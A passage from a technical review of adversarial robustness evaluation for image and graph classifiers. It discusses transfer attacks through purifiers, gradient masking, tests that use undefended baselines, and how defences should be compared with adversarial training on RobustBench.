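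Every pair of purifiers had a positive similarity by this measure, but some of that similarity could arise even if their maps were unrelated. Suppose two purifiers each assign +1 to 90% of locations and −1 to the rest, independently of each other. Their cosine similarity would still be (0.9 − 0.1)², or 0.64, on average. The researchers would need to compare the measured similarities with those of randomly shuffled maps to find out how much is due to the purifiers favouring the same locations.

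### One attack against eight purifiers

The transfer results for purifiers are more convincing than their maps. The attack, PGDTransfer, treats a purifier and an ordinary ResNet-50 classifier as one network and runs PGD through both. The surrogate purifier, DDIM, is a fast diffusion model that removes noise in three steps. Because DDIM's output is partly random, the attack averages the gradient over five runs at each of PGD's 40 steps.

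The researchers then tested the finished images on eight other purifiers at a budget of 4/255. Each row gives the percentage of 500 images that the classifier got wrong after purification:

| Purifier | No attack | PGD on the classifier alone | PGD through DDIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging filter | 13.0 | 31.4 | 94.2 |
| Gaussian filter with noise | 11.0 | 32.8 | 96.2 |
| JPEG | 10.6 | 19.4 | 82.2 |
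| DiffPure | 4.8 | 6.0 | 63.6 |
| MimicDiffusion | 7.6 | 24.8 | 80.8 |
| ContrastDiff | 4.6 | 5.0 | 58.0 |
| DCDefense | 4.4 | 6.0 | 69.6 |
| SSNI | 2.2 | 6.2 | 91.2 |

*Shared Vulnerabilities* reports an average success rate of 80.4% for the attack through DDIM, but this includes 87.6% for the classifier with no purifier. The average over the eight purifiers is 79.5%. PGD on the classifier alone averages only 16.5% over the same purifiers, so someone who tested only that attack would conclude that the purifiers worked well. About 7 points of each average are errors that occur without any attack.

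Uesato and colleagues had already broken the denoiser HGD by attacking through it. The purifier results also show that an attacker does not need the target's own purifier. But a weak substitute is not enough. When the attack went through the averaging filter instead of DDIM, it fooled the system with DiffPure only 7.4% of the time. Changes that survive a weak filter may rely on details that a diffusion model removes.

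The attacker also has an important advantage in these tests because every system uses the same ResNet-50 and the attacker knows its parameters. The researchers kept the classifier the same to isolate the effect of the purifier, and they rightly point out that a shared classifier does not guarantee success, as the failure of the averaging filter shows. But attacks could succeed much less often against a system with an unknown classifier. The result is most relevant to someone who adds a private purifier to a public classifier.

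### Robust classifiers still resist

Attacks transfer much less well between adversarially trained classifiers than between ordinary ones. The same paper tested every pairing of four robust architectures at 4/255, using only images that every classifier had got right before the attack. PGD succeeded on an average of 5.8% of images, with individual pairs ranging from 1.4% to 13.6%. OPS did about the same, at 5.9%, despite its large lead on ordinary networks.

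Building the attack on a defended surrogate raises its success rate against a defended model, but the rate stays low. PGD fooled the robust ResNet-50 on only 0.4% of images when built on an ordinary ResNet-50, and on about 7% when built on the other robust networks. Fenaux and colleagues likewise found that their attacks added at most about 8 points of error to defended ImageNet networks at the same budget.

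The contrast with purifiers probably arises because adversarial training changes the classifier itself, while a purifier leaves an ordinary classifier in place. Anything harmful that gets past a purifier reaches a classifier that is easily fooled. After adversarial training, fewer images have an adversarial example within the budget. Even with the target's own gradients, PGD fooled the four robust classifiers on only 14.2% to 42.0% of images. The paper's subtitle, *One Breach Exposes the Family*, fits its purifiers much better than its robust classifiers.

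This resistance depends on the perturbation budget. At 16/255, the average transfer rate between the robust classifiers rose to 37.2% for PGD and 48.5% for OPS. The defended targets in *Defense That Attacks* were attacked at the same budget but had been trained at only 2/255, which helps to explain why their accuracy fell to 13.16%.

### Should a defender keep the defence secret?

If attackers do better by matching the target, a defender might gain by not revealing whether a model is defended. Fenaux and colleagues analyse this as a game. The defender chooses an undefended or a defended target, and the attacker chooses an undefended or a defended surrogate. The attacker wants the target's error rate to be as high as possible and the defender wants it to be as low as possible. For VNI-FGSM on ImageNet, the error rates in percent are:

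| | Undefended target | Defended target |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended surrogate | 58.16 | 30.01 |
| Defended surrogate | 34.84 | 36.41 |

If the defender always uses a defended model, the attacker's best reply is a defended surrogate, which gives an error rate of 36.41%. But against that surrogate, an undefended target would have a slightly lower error rate, 34.84%. If the defender switches to an undefended target, the attacker can switch to an undefended surrogate and raise the error rate to 58.16%. Neither side has a single best choice, so both do best by choosing at random.

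The defender uses an undefended model with a probability q that makes the attacker's two options equally good:

58.16q + 30.01(1 − q) = 34.84q + 36.41(1 − q)

The solution is q = 6.40/29.72, or 21.53%. By the same calculation, the attacker uses an undefended surrogate 5.28% of the time. When both sides follow these probabilities, the error rate is 36.07%.

If the defender has to reveal which model is in use, the attacker can always match the attack to it. The defender then does best with a defended model. Disclosure raises the error rate by 0.34 percentage points, from 36.07% to 36.41%.

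Fenaux and colleagues found a penalty of 0.02 to 1.04 points in 11 of the 18 combinations of attack and dataset. In the more realistic version, where the attacker can also choose among the nine attacks, the penalty was 0.18 points on ImageNet and zero on CIFAR-10.

### How much does the game support secrecy?

The 0.34 points come from the undefended models' better clean accuracy, not from better protection. Against a defended surrogate, an undefended target has an error rate 1.57 points lower than a defended one. The defender uses it 21.53% of the time, and 0.2153 × 1.57 is 0.34. But without an attack, undefended models already make 4.12 points fewer errors. Subtracting the clean error from each cell gives the errors that the attack adds:

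| | Undefended target | Defended target |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended surrogate | 33.94 | 1.67 |
| Defended surrogate | 10.62 | 8.07 |

A defended target is now better whichever surrogate the attacker uses, so the defender has no reason to choose at random and loses nothing by disclosing the defence. Total error is still a reasonable payoff for someone who cares about every mistake on an attacked image, whatever its cause. But the original game does not show that hiding the defence reduces the harm done by this attack.

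The same correction removes most of the other differences. The largest, 1.04 points for AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, falls to 0.27, and no other exceeds 0.05. Even the uncorrected effect is small compared with the uncertainty in the data. On 5,000 images, the standard error for a single model's error rate near 36% is about 0.7 points. Some of this uncertainty cancels out when models are tested on the same images, but the averages also depend on which networks were available for download.

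The game also defines disclosure narrowly, because the transparent defender has to commit to one model and say which it is. A defender who announced only the policy, "undefended 21.53% of the time", and kept each random choice private would still get an error rate of 36.07%. The 0.34 points therefore support keeping the random choices secret, but not hiding the existence or design of the defence.

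Secrecy could protect a defended model more if the attacker wrongly assumes it is undefended. When the attacker uses an undefended surrogate, the error rate is 30.01% instead of 36.41%. But this protection lasts only as long as the attacker makes that assumption, and an attacker who knows that defences are common has good reason to try a defended surrogate first.

Fenaux and colleagues suggest that a defender might gain more by mixing several different defences, but the defences would need to have different weaknesses. Switching at random among those eight purifiers, for example, would not stop an attack that fools each of them more than half the time.

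A second attempt would also weaken the case for mixing in an undefended model. The attacker could submit two images, one built on each kind of surrogate. Against an undefended target, one or both would succeed at least 58.16% of the time. Against a defended target, the rate would probably be only a little above 36.41%, because most of that model's errors are on images it gets wrong anyway. Using the undefended model even occasionally would then raise the error rate.

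## How do undefended models expose a faulty evaluation?

A white-box attack can fail because the defended model is robust, or because the attack missed adversarial examples that exist. Undefended models help researchers tell these cases apart. An attack built on an undefended model may fool the defended model where the white-box attack did not. Researchers can also run the white-box attack on a copy of the model without the defence, where it should succeed.

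### Gradient masking

Gradient masking is a common reason white-box attacks fail. The defence makes the model's gradients useless to an attacker, but adversarial examples still exist.

A step function in front of a classifier has this effect. Take the earlier linear classifier, with 3,072 inputs and weights of +0.01 or −0.01, and suppose that the defence first rounds every pixel value v down to a multiple of 8:

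r(v) = 8 · ⌊v/8⌋

Every value from 120 to 127 becomes 120, so a tiny change to the input usually has no effect on the output. The slope is zero except at the jumps, where it is undefined. FGSM multiplies the budget by the sign of the slope, which is zero, so it returns the original image. PGD never moves from its random starting point.

Suppose the attacker instead ignores the rounding and uses the gradient of the bare classifier. With a budget of 8/255, the attack moves each value by 8 against the sign of its weight, and the rounded value also moves by exactly 8. Except on values too close to 0 or 255 to move that far, the attack works as if there were no defence, and the margin falls by about 0.96. The rounding therefore disabled the white-box attack but did not make the classifier more robust.

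Masking is often accidental. *Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy* (2021) mentions numerical instability as one cause of missing or incorrect gradients. According to Carlini and colleagues, adversarial training against a single-step attack can also cause masking, because it can leave the network with gradients that point in a useless direction near each image. Because these gradients are not zero, nothing looks wrong in the code.

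### Comparing white-box and transfer attacks

A white-box attacker can do everything that a transfer attacker can, including submitting an image made on another model. For an image x that the target classifies correctly, let T(x) be 1 if the transfer attack fools the target and 0 if it does not. Let W(x) be the same for the white-box attack that the researchers ran, and W*(x) for the best possible white-box attack at the same budget. Then

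W*(x) ≥ T(x) and W*(x) ≥ W(x)

If a transfer attack succeeds on an input where the white-box attack fails (T(x) = 1 and W(x) = 0), then an adversarial example exists that the white-box attack missed, so W*(x) = 1. The same argument applies to query-based attacks and random noise. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), by Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, therefore treats black-box attacks that outperform white-box ones as a sign of masked gradients.

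Masking is one possible cause, but the white-box attack may also have taken too few steps or contained a bug. A few misses are normal, and occurred even on the network trained by Mądry and colleagues. If there are many, Carlini and colleagues advise looking for something the missed images have in common.

Comparing a transfer attack with a white-box attack can reveal that the white-box attack is weak, but it cannot show that the white-box attack is strong. *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) tested two models inspired by the eye and the brain, using images that these models and an ordinary ResNet all classified correctly. Attacks transferred from the ResNet did less damage than PGD run directly on the models, so the comparison revealed no problem. But PGD could still have been weak if the transfer attack was even weaker.

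This seems to have happened with *Adversarial Defense by Restricting the Hidden Space of Deep Neural Networks* (2019), by Mustafa, Khan and colleagues. They argued that their defence did not mask gradients, partly because white-box attacks did more damage than black-box ones. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues later tested the defence in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022). Its accuracy was 32.32% under the original PGD attack, 8.16% under an improved version of PGD and 0.71% under FAB, another gradient attack. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) points out that a truly robust model should not lose much accuracy when researchers switch to a stronger attack.

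### The worst result for each image

Average success rates can hide a failed check. Suppose a model classifies 100 images correctly before any attack. A white-box attack fools it on 50 of them and a transfer attack on 30, so the white-box attack looks stronger. The results for individual images might be:

| | Transfer attack succeeds | Transfer attack fails |
|---|---|---|
| White-box attack succeeds | 10 | 40 |
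| White-box attack fails | 20 | 30 |

The white-box attack missed at least 20 adversarial examples, so the model's worst-case accuracy is at most 30%, not the 50% measured with that attack.

Counting an image as wrong if any attack succeeds on it avoids this problem. If c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the combined accuracy is

mean over x of [ min over a of c(a(x)) ]

where a ranges over all the attacks. This can never exceed the accuracy under the best single attack. Carlini and colleagues say that the two figures are often close in practice, but the averages alone do not show whether they are. With success rates of 50% and 30%, the combined accuracy could be anywhere from 20% to 50%.

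Randomised defences need extra care because the model may classify the same image correctly one time and incorrectly the next. If it has a 5% chance of misclassifying an image whatever the attacker does, ten attempts will produce at least one error 40% of the time. Submitting the unaltered image ten times as well would show how many of the errors come from chance.

### Testing the attack on an undefended copy

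Carlini and colleagues recommend three tests that use an undefended model:

| Test | If the attack succeeds | If the attack fails |
|---|---|---|
| Build the attack on the undefended baseline and submit the images to the defended model | The defended model is vulnerable | The defence may have removed the weaknesses or only moved them |
| Remove the protective parts, keep any other changes and attack the copy directly | The other changes do not block the attack | The other changes probably block the attack |
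| Add the defence's non-differentiable parts to an undefended model and attack it directly | Those parts alone do not block the attack | Those parts probably mask the gradient |

One suggestion for the transfer test is to continue the attack until the surrogate gives the wrong answer with high confidence. Small differences between the surrogate and the defended model are then less likely to undo the error. If the images still fail to transfer, the result is inconclusive, because the defended model's weaknesses may be hidden from this attack.

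The other two tests are useful when a defence has several parts. Suppose a team adversarially trains a network and also rounds its inputs to save memory. A copy with the same rounding but ordinary training should be easy to fool. If PGD fails on it, the rounding is interfering with the attack, so PGD's failure on the full defence is not evidence of robustness.

The team can then keep the rounding but replace its gradient. In the backward pass differentiable approximation, or BPDA, the image passes through the rounding as usual, but the attacker calculates the slope as if the rounding had left the image unchanged:

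∇ₓ L(f(r(x)), y) ≈ ∇_z L(f(z), y), at z = r(x)

This works well when r(x) is close to x. In the linear example, it gives every input its proper slope again.

Researchers can also test an attack by weakening the defence instead of removing it. They can fix any random choices the defence makes at one value, or lower its strength if that is adjustable. An attack that still fails on the weakened model is probably faulty.

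However, an attack that succeeds on a model with its defence removed may still be too weak against the defended model. The defence may mask gradients, and removing it also removes that obstacle to the attack.

### Planting an adversarial example

Zimmermann and colleagues designed a test that avoids this problem. They modify the defended model so that it is certain to have adversarial examples but keeps most of its original layers. For each test image, they proceed as follows:

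1. They generate random altered images, some well inside the ε-ball around the original and one or more exactly on its boundary.
2. They pass these images through the defended network without its last layer.
3. They train a new last layer to separate the inner images from the boundary images. It must do so perfectly, or they skip the test image.
4. They run the defence's original attack on the new two-class model. The unaltered image belongs to the inner class, so every boundary image is an adversarial example within the budget.

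The test score is the share of test images for which the attack finds an adversarial example. Zimmermann and colleagues set the pass mark at 0.95. If the original layers mask gradients, they still mask them in the new model, so a gradient attack will probably score low.

The score means little if the test is too easy, so the researchers also test random images, about as many as the attack uses. A good attack should clearly beat this random search. Training the last layer on more inner images makes the test harder, and planting more boundary images makes it easier. The researchers recommend starting with the hardest version and making it easier until the attack almost always succeeds, then comparing the attack with random search.

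For defences that reject suspicious images, Zimmermann and colleagues use two versions of their test. The attack must find a planted example that the detector accepts in one version, and one that the detector rejects in the other. An attack that ignores the detector might pass one version but should not pass both.

They applied the test to 13 published defences, and the original evaluations of 11 failed. Other researchers had already broken nine of the 11. Zimmermann and colleagues broke the other two themselves:

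- The original attack on a defence by Sarkar and colleagues scored 0.04. The evaluation code had let some of the model's internal statistics change during the attack. After the researchers fixed this and raised the number of PGD steps from 20 to 75, the attack scored 1.0, and the defence's accuracy fell from 60.15% to at most 1%.
- The original attack on a detector by Yang and colleagues ignored the detector and scored 0.26 and 0.63 on the two versions. A new attack on both the classifier and the detector scored 0.99 and lowered the reported accuracy from 99% to below 12%.

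The test missed two faulty evaluations. In one, the attack pushed the model's prediction away from its original prediction instead of the true label, so it sometimes corrected the model's mistakes. The test could not detect this because the modified model's prediction is always correct before the attack. In the other, random search succeeded more than 75% of the time, so the test was too easy.

A failing score means that the attack provides little evidence of robustness, but it does not prove that the defence's reported accuracy is wrong. In four of the 13 cases, the improved attack broke the defence but still failed the test, scoring below 0.95. The study also does not show how often a sound evaluation would fail the test, because all 13 defences were much weaker than reported.

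### A front end that stops gradient attacks

Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa (2024), in *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks*, built a defence that looked excellent in standard tests but gave almost no protection. They put a small denoising network, the front end, before an ordinary classifier and adversarially trained only the front end, for at most one pass through the data and with very small updates. The front end barely changes the image and has no rounding or other steps that would make the gradient zero.

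They also tested ensembles of three such models, one of which is chosen at random each time the attacker asks for an answer or a gradient. The table gives accuracies in percent for ResNet-18 classifiers on 500 CIFAR-10 images, with a budget of 8/255. Square needs no gradients, and the bypass attack is a form of BPDA that takes its gradients from the classifier without the front end:

| Model | Clean | PGD | Square | Bypass |
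|---|---|---|---|---|
| One classifier | 91 | 0 | 1 | – |
| One classifier with front end | 91 | 88 | 1 | 0 |
| Three classifiers | 92 | 2 | 76 | – |
| Three classifiers with front ends | 91 | 89 | 74 | 3 |

The undefended rows show what each part of the defence does. The front end stops PGD but has no effect on Square. Random switching stops most Square attacks, even without front ends, but has little effect on PGD. Together they resist both attacks, but the ensemble is almost completely vulnerable to an attacker who bypasses the front ends.

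AutoAttack, on which the RobustBench ranking is based, gave badly misleading results. For randomised models, its usual version contains only gradient attacks. Boytsov and colleagues added Square, but their best ensembles still rivalled the leading RobustBench models trained without extra data:

| Dataset and budget | Clean | AutoAttack | Bypass | Best RobustBench model, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
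| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 96 | 74 | 5 | 66.6 |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 86 | 54 | 3 | 36.9 |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 82 | 63 | 0 | 59.6 |

A simple transfer attack also exposed the defence's weakness in another experiment, where Boytsov and colleagues added front ends to classifiers they had adversarially trained at 2/255. An ensemble of these models scored 94.4% on clean CIFAR-10 images and 90.8% under AutoAttack at 8/255. Adversarial images made on the same classifiers without front ends lowered the ensemble's accuracy to 18.2%. At least 72.6% of the test images therefore had adversarial examples that AutoAttack had missed.

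Two other results suggested that the evaluation was faulty. Models with front ends kept some accuracy even when the attacker could change every pixel value by the full range. Such an attacker could replace a picture of a dog with a picture of a cat, so the attack had clearly failed. A gradient-free version of PGD also did more damage than ordinary PGD to some models with front ends, although it did less damage, as it should, to three ordinary adversarially trained networks.

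The denoiser HGD had the opposite weakness. It resisted transferred images but not attacks on the whole system. An evaluation that used only transferred images, or only attacks on the whole system, would have missed one of these failures.

### DiffPure and smooth perturbations

DiffPure is harder to judge. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, introduced it as a way to protect existing classifiers without retraining them. The noise that it adds to an image before denoising depends on a setting, α:

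noisy image = √α · image + √(1 − α) · noise

A smaller α means more noise, which hides more of the attacker's changes but also more of the picture itself.

Nie and colleagues evaluated DiffPure more carefully than many earlier purifiers. Their adaptive attack computed gradients through the whole denoising process and averaged them over 20 random runs. Under AutoAttack, DiffPure with a WideResNet kept 70.64% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 (89.02% clean) and 44.39% on ImageNet at 4/255 (71.16% clean). DiffPure passed the main check, because images transferred from the undefended classifiers reduced its accuracy much less than the adaptive attack did.

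One of their other results is ambiguous. On CIFAR-10, when they replaced the random denoising with a version that follows a fixed path, accuracy under attack fell from 70.64% to 39.86%, while clean accuracy rose slightly. They suggest that randomness makes the model more robust, but it could also have made the gradients too noisy for the attack to work well.

Zhao and colleagues later tested DiffPure on ImageNet with a much wider range of transfer attacks, at a perturbation limit of 16/255. The system misclassified 8.3% of the images without an attack. The smooth patterns of the CDA generator raised the error rate to 62.0%, far more than plain PGD did. RFA, an attack built on an adversarially trained surrogate, raised it to 69.4%. RFA caused error rates of 68.7% to 81.1% on four undefended networks, so DiffPure seems to have given little protection against it.

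Zhao and colleagues attribute this to the kind of noise DiffPure uses. Random noise at each pixel obscures fine detail, and the diffusion model then replaces that detail. A smooth pattern across many pixels survives, because noise strong enough to hide it would also hide much of the picture.

Zhao and colleagues conclude that DiffPure gives a false sense of security, but their test does not show that the original evaluation was wrong. Their budget of 16/255 was four times the one Nie and colleagues used on ImageNet. A white-box attack at that budget might have done even more damage than the transfer attacks, so their results are not evidence that a transfer attack succeeded where a white-box attack failed. RFA also depends heavily on the budget. At 8/255, its error rates on the four undefended networks were only 17.6% to 32.5%, and Zhao and colleagues do not report results for DiffPure at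 that budget.

*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* provides stronger evidence against the original figures. It reports an attack through another diffusion purifier at the original ImageNet budget of 4/255. With a ResNet-50 behind DiffPure, only about 38% of the initially correct answers stayed correct under this attack. In the original evaluation with a ResNet-50, accuracy fell from 67.79% to 40.93%, so about 60% stayed correct. Since a white-box attacker could have submitted the same images, the original attack was probably too weak. But the two studies used different images and perhaps different DiffPure settings, so a firm conclusion would require running both attacks on the same system and comparing the results image by image.

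## When is a defence better than its baseline?

A defence is better than its baseline if the defended model is more accurate than the baseline when each faces the strongest attack found against it. The two attacks may differ, but they must follow the same threat model, and the defence's loss of clean accuracy must be acceptable. When researchers re-evaluated published defences with similar tests, many turned out to be little or no better than no defence.

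### The decision rule

Let R(m) be the combined accuracy of a model m, meaning the fraction of images it classifies correctly under every attack that researchers have tried on it. A defended model D is better than a baseline U if R(D) − R(U) is larger than sampling error could explain and attacks are common enough for this gain to outweigh D's loss of accuracy on clean images. The break-even calculation from the four-cell table shows how common attacks must be.

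Under a shared threat model, the attacker has the same budget, access and number of attempts against both models. If the defended model's parameters are secret, the baseline's must be secret too. Otherwise, the measured benefit of the defence includes the benefit of secrecy, which an undefended model could also have.

Both scores are upper limits on worst-case accuracy, so a weak attack on the defended model makes the measured gain too large, and a weak attack on the baseline makes it too small. With image classifiers, the error is usually on the defended side, because plain PGD already brings an ordinary network close to 0% accuracy. Most of the effort should therefore go into attacking the defended model. It also takes little work to try every attack built for either model on the other one.

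### Why a shared set of attacks favours the defence

Many evaluations build one set of adversarial examples on the undefended model and show it to both. We can express the resulting bias with the obscurity of Uesato and colleagues, which is a model's accuracy under an attack minus its worst-case accuracy:

measured gain = true gain + obscurity of D − obscurity of U

Under a white-box attack, the undefended model U has an obscurity near zero. The obscurity of the defended model D can be as large as its entire measured accuracy, so the measured gain may be mostly or wholly false.

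*Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* (Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from outside image classification. Graph neural networks classify the nodes of a graph partly by the links between them. In Cora ML, one of the study's two main datasets, the nodes are scientific papers and the links are citations. The attacker's budget is the number of links it can add or remove, set as a share of all the links in the graph. The undefended baseline is a GCN, a standard graph neural network.

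The researchers sorted 49 published defences into categories and chose seven, usually the most cited in each category, before running any experiments. They designed attacks for each defence with full knowledge of it, then tried the altered graphs on all the other models too. Their score summarises accuracy over a range of budgets. It is 0 for a model that does no better than a classifier that ignores the links, and 1 for a perfect model. These are the scores on Cora ML when the attacker alters the graph after training:

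| Model | Attack built on the undefended GCN | Attack built on the model itself |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended GCN | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Jaccard-GCN | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| RGCN | 0.28 | 0.22 |
| ProGNN | 0.27 | 0.21 |
| GNNGuard | 0.39 | 0.15 |
| GRAND | 0.36 | 0.23 |
| Soft-Median-GDC | 0.40 | 0.29 |
| SVD-GCN | 0.28 | 0.02 |

All seven defences beat the undefended network on the shared set of attacks. When each model faces its own attack, only Soft-Median-GDC is clearly ahead, three defences are within 0.02 of the baseline, and the other three are worse than it.

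GNNGuard falls from second best to second worst. It filters out links between dissimilar nodes, which makes it harder to mislead by adding links, but an attacker who knows this can delete links instead. In attacks on single nodes, deletions made up about 14% of the changes against GNNGuard and 2% against the GCN.

A shared set built on the defended model has the opposite bias. The graphs that reduced GNNGuard to 0.15 left the GCN at 0.38, so comparing the two models on those graphs alone would make the defence look much worse than it is.

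Across both datasets and all settings, almost half of the defences did worse than the GCN, and most of the others made no meaningful difference. Attacks designed for each defence lowered the robustness scores by an average of 40% compared with attacks transferred from a GCN. Mujkanovic and colleagues needed only about half an hour to develop a first working attack designed for Jaccard-GCN, and three days for one designed for SVD-GCN.

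The comparison with the baseline was also fairer than usual, because the researchers first tuned each defence and the GCN to be as robust as they could make them without changing their clean accuracy. The ranking still depended on the dataset. GRAND did well on the other dataset, Citeseer, but less well on Cora ML, so a win on one dataset may not carry over to another.

### Re-evaluations of image defences

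By 2020, image researchers had largely accepted that a defence must be tested against an adaptive attack. Almost no new defences were tested this way in 2017, about a third were in 2018, and nearly all were by 2020. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, examined whether these attacks were good enough. They chose thirteen defences from three leading machine-learning conferences, each based on a different idea, and gave themselves white-box access to each under the threat model its creators had specified.

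The new attacks got past all thirteen defences. For most of them, accuracy fell to that of a baseline model, so the defence had added nothing. The creators of twelve of the defences acknowledged that the attacks worked, and those of the thirteenth did not reply. The new attacks were simpler than the ones in the original papers. A common mistake in those papers was to reuse an adaptive attack that had broken an earlier defence without changing it to suit the new one.

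Tramèr and colleagues chose their thirteen defences for variety, so we can't use their results to estimate what share of all defences would fail. They also allow that some of the underlying ideas may improve robustness in another form. But their results show that when a defence withstands an adaptive attack by its own creators, this is only weak evidence that it improves on the baseline.

A defence that fails against white-box attacks might still help against a weaker attacker. Mahmood, Gurevin and colleagues (2021), in *Beware the Black-Box*, tested this for nine defences on CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of clothes. Their attacker sends training images to the target, trains a surrogate on the labels it returns, and builds the attack on the surrogate, much as Papernot and colleagues did in 2016. The perturbation budgets were 0.05 of the brightness range for CIFAR-10,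 or about 13/255, and 0.1 for Fashion-MNIST. Most of the defended networks had the same architecture as the undefended one.

On each dataset, seven of the nine defences improved accuracy under attack by less than 25 percentage points over the undefended network. The paper gives this figure as 25%, but calculates it by subtracting the undefended network's accuracy from the defended network's. A rise from 10% to 30% would therefore count as a 20% improvement, although the relative increase is 200%.

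The exceptions on CIFAR-10 were BUZz and Odds. BUZz gives several classifiers differently transformed copies of an image and rejects the image if the classifiers disagree. Odds adds random noise to copies of the image and applies a statistical test to the classifier's scores. Against the momentum attack MI-FGSM, one version of BUZz gained 66.7 points and Odds gained 31.9. On Fashion-MNIST, the exceptions were BUZz and BaRT, which applies a random series of transformations to each image.

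A threshold of 25 points is a poor guide to whether a defence is worth using, because it ignores the loss of clean accuracy. The version of BUZz with the 66.7-point gain lost 17.1 points of clean accuracy, so it improves overall accuracy only if attackers alter more than about 20% of inputs. A defence that gained 10 points and lost half a point of clean accuracy would fall far short of the threshold, but would improve overall accuracy once attackers altered 5% of inputs.

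The strongest version of BaRT on CIFAR-10 had a clean accuracy of about 48%, more than 40 points below the undefended network's. It was also less accurate than the undefended network under attack in most of the tests.

Another of the nine defences, k-WTA, had also been among the thirteen that Tramèr and colleagues broke. It keeps only the k largest outputs of each layer and sets the rest to zero, which masks the gradient. Tramèr and colleagues had attacked it with 400 steps of PGD and a better estimate of the gradient. The attacks by Mahmood and colleagues needed no gradient from the target, and against them k-WTA did about as well as the undefended network or slightly worse. The defence had failed the white-box test, and it did not help against these weaker attackers either.

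### A fair baseline

The baseline should differ from the defended model only in the defence. Otherwise some of the measured gain or loss may come from something else.

The architecture makes a large difference to the clean cost. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compared 186 defended models from RobustBench with several kinds of undefended model. The table gives the average loss of clean accuracy in percentage points:

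| Dataset and budget | Against the best undefended model | Against a matching architecture |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 12.0 | 7.6 |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 29.5 | 17.5 |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 17.9 | 8.5 |

The middle column is relevant to someone who could otherwise use the best undefended model available. The right-hand column better estimates the drop in performance caused by the defence itself. It is imperfect because about half of the matches use a related architecture instead of the same one. With exact matches only, the drop for CIFAR-100 shrinks to 14.0 points, though this covers just ten models.

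The defended model and its baseline should also train on the same data. Many of the most robust networks train on extra images, real or generated by another model. If the baseline does not, the comparison measures the combined effect of the defence and the extra images.

Differences in preprocessing or software can affect a comparison between models. In May 2022, RobustBench corrected an unnecessary resizing step in its test on corrupted ImageNet images, and the top two models changed places. Mahmood and colleagues ran the k-WTA network in different software from the undefended one, and they attribute its slightly lower clean accuracy to that difference rather than to the defence.

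The last requirement is equal training effort. A team that tries fifty settings for its defence but uses the default settings for the baseline gives the defence an unfair advantage, even if everything else matches.

Using an old baseline can break several of these rules at once. Wang and colleagues recommend the current weights for the standard ResNets, which are more robust than the older ones. Suppose a team adds a defence to a ResNet-50 with the new weights, and the defended network gets 45% of images right under a transfer attack. An undefended ResNet-50 might get 40% right with the new weights and 30% with the old ones. The defence has gained 5 points, but comparing it with the old network would suggest a gain of 15.

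If the old network is also less accurate on clean images, comparing a defence with it understates the loss of clean accuracy too. Bunzel deliberately used the original weights for ImageNet, so the 8.5-point loss in the table may be too low for defended networks that benefited from newer training methods.

However, the newest baseline is not always the fairest. If the defended network was trained the older way, comparing it with an undefended network trained the newer way would make the defence look worse than it is. The choice of baseline probably matters less under white-box attack, where both undefended networks would score close to zero.

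### Adversarial training as the harder comparison

A defence should at least beat an undefended classifier. Strong white-box attacks reduce an ordinary classifier's accuracy to about 0%, so even a poor defence can do better. Someone choosing a defence needs to know whether it improves on the best existing ones. Against attacks that make small changes to every pixel, most of the best defences use adversarial training.

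Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, in *RobustBench*, list the accuracies of such models. These figures, in percent, are from May 2026:

| Dataset and budget | Model | Clean | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Undefended WideResNet-28-10 | 94.78 | 0.00 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Most robust WideResNet-28-10 | 92.16 | 67.73 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Most robust overall (WideResNet-94-16) | 93.68 | 73.71 |
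| ImageNet, 4/255 | Undefended ResNet-50 | 76.52 | 0.00 |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | Most robust ResNet-50 | 64.02 | 34.96 |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | Most robust overall (Swin-L) | 78.62 | 59.68 |

For CIFAR-100 at 8/255, the most robust model had 75.22% clean accuracy and 42.66% under attack.

The least robust defended network in the CIFAR-10 list has 41.44% accuracy under attack. A new defence with 30% accuracy would be 30 points above the undefended network but below all 75 defended ones.

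The ImageNet rows also show why the two models must have the same architecture. The leading defended model is 2.1 points more accurate on clean images than the undefended one, but it is a large vision transformer and the undefended model is an older convolutional network, so the comparison hides the clean accuracy lost to the defence. Between the two ResNet-50s, the defence lowers clean accuracy by 12.5 points and raises accuracy under attack by 35 points, so it is worthwhile only if attackers alter more than about 26% of inputs.

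RobustBench mostly uses AutoAttack, which is not adaptive, so it restricts the defences it accepts. A defence must have gradients that are not generally zero, give the same answer every time, and classify without running an optimisation procedure. The ban on randomness excludes the ensembles of Boytsov and colleagues, whose measured accuracy under AutoAttack was far too high. RobustBench also invites researchers to submit adaptive attacks, because it aims to list the lowest accuracy anyone has found for each model.

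The choice between these two baselines is especially important for a defence added to an adversarially trained network. MeanSparse, which modifies a network after training, appears six times in the RobustBench tables. In each case, an adversarially trained network of the same architecture without MeanSparse has slightly higher clean accuracy and is 0.3 to 2.1 points more accurate under attack. The best MeanSparse network scores 73.10% under attack on CIFAR-10, which is 73 points more than an undefended network but less than the 73.71% of the adversarially trained network without MeanSparse.

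The comparison with the baseline also depends on the attack. Bunzel reports an accuracy of 75.28% for the same MeanSparse network under AutoAttack, which is 1.6 points above the plain network. The figure in the RobustBench table is 0.6 points below the plain network. RobustBench generally lists the lowest known accuracy, so a stronger attack probably explains the difference.

Tramèr and colleagues found that many combinations of adversarial training with another defence were less robust than adversarial training alone. If the added defence stops the training attack from finding adversarial examples, the network never learns to resist them, and a better attack can find them later.

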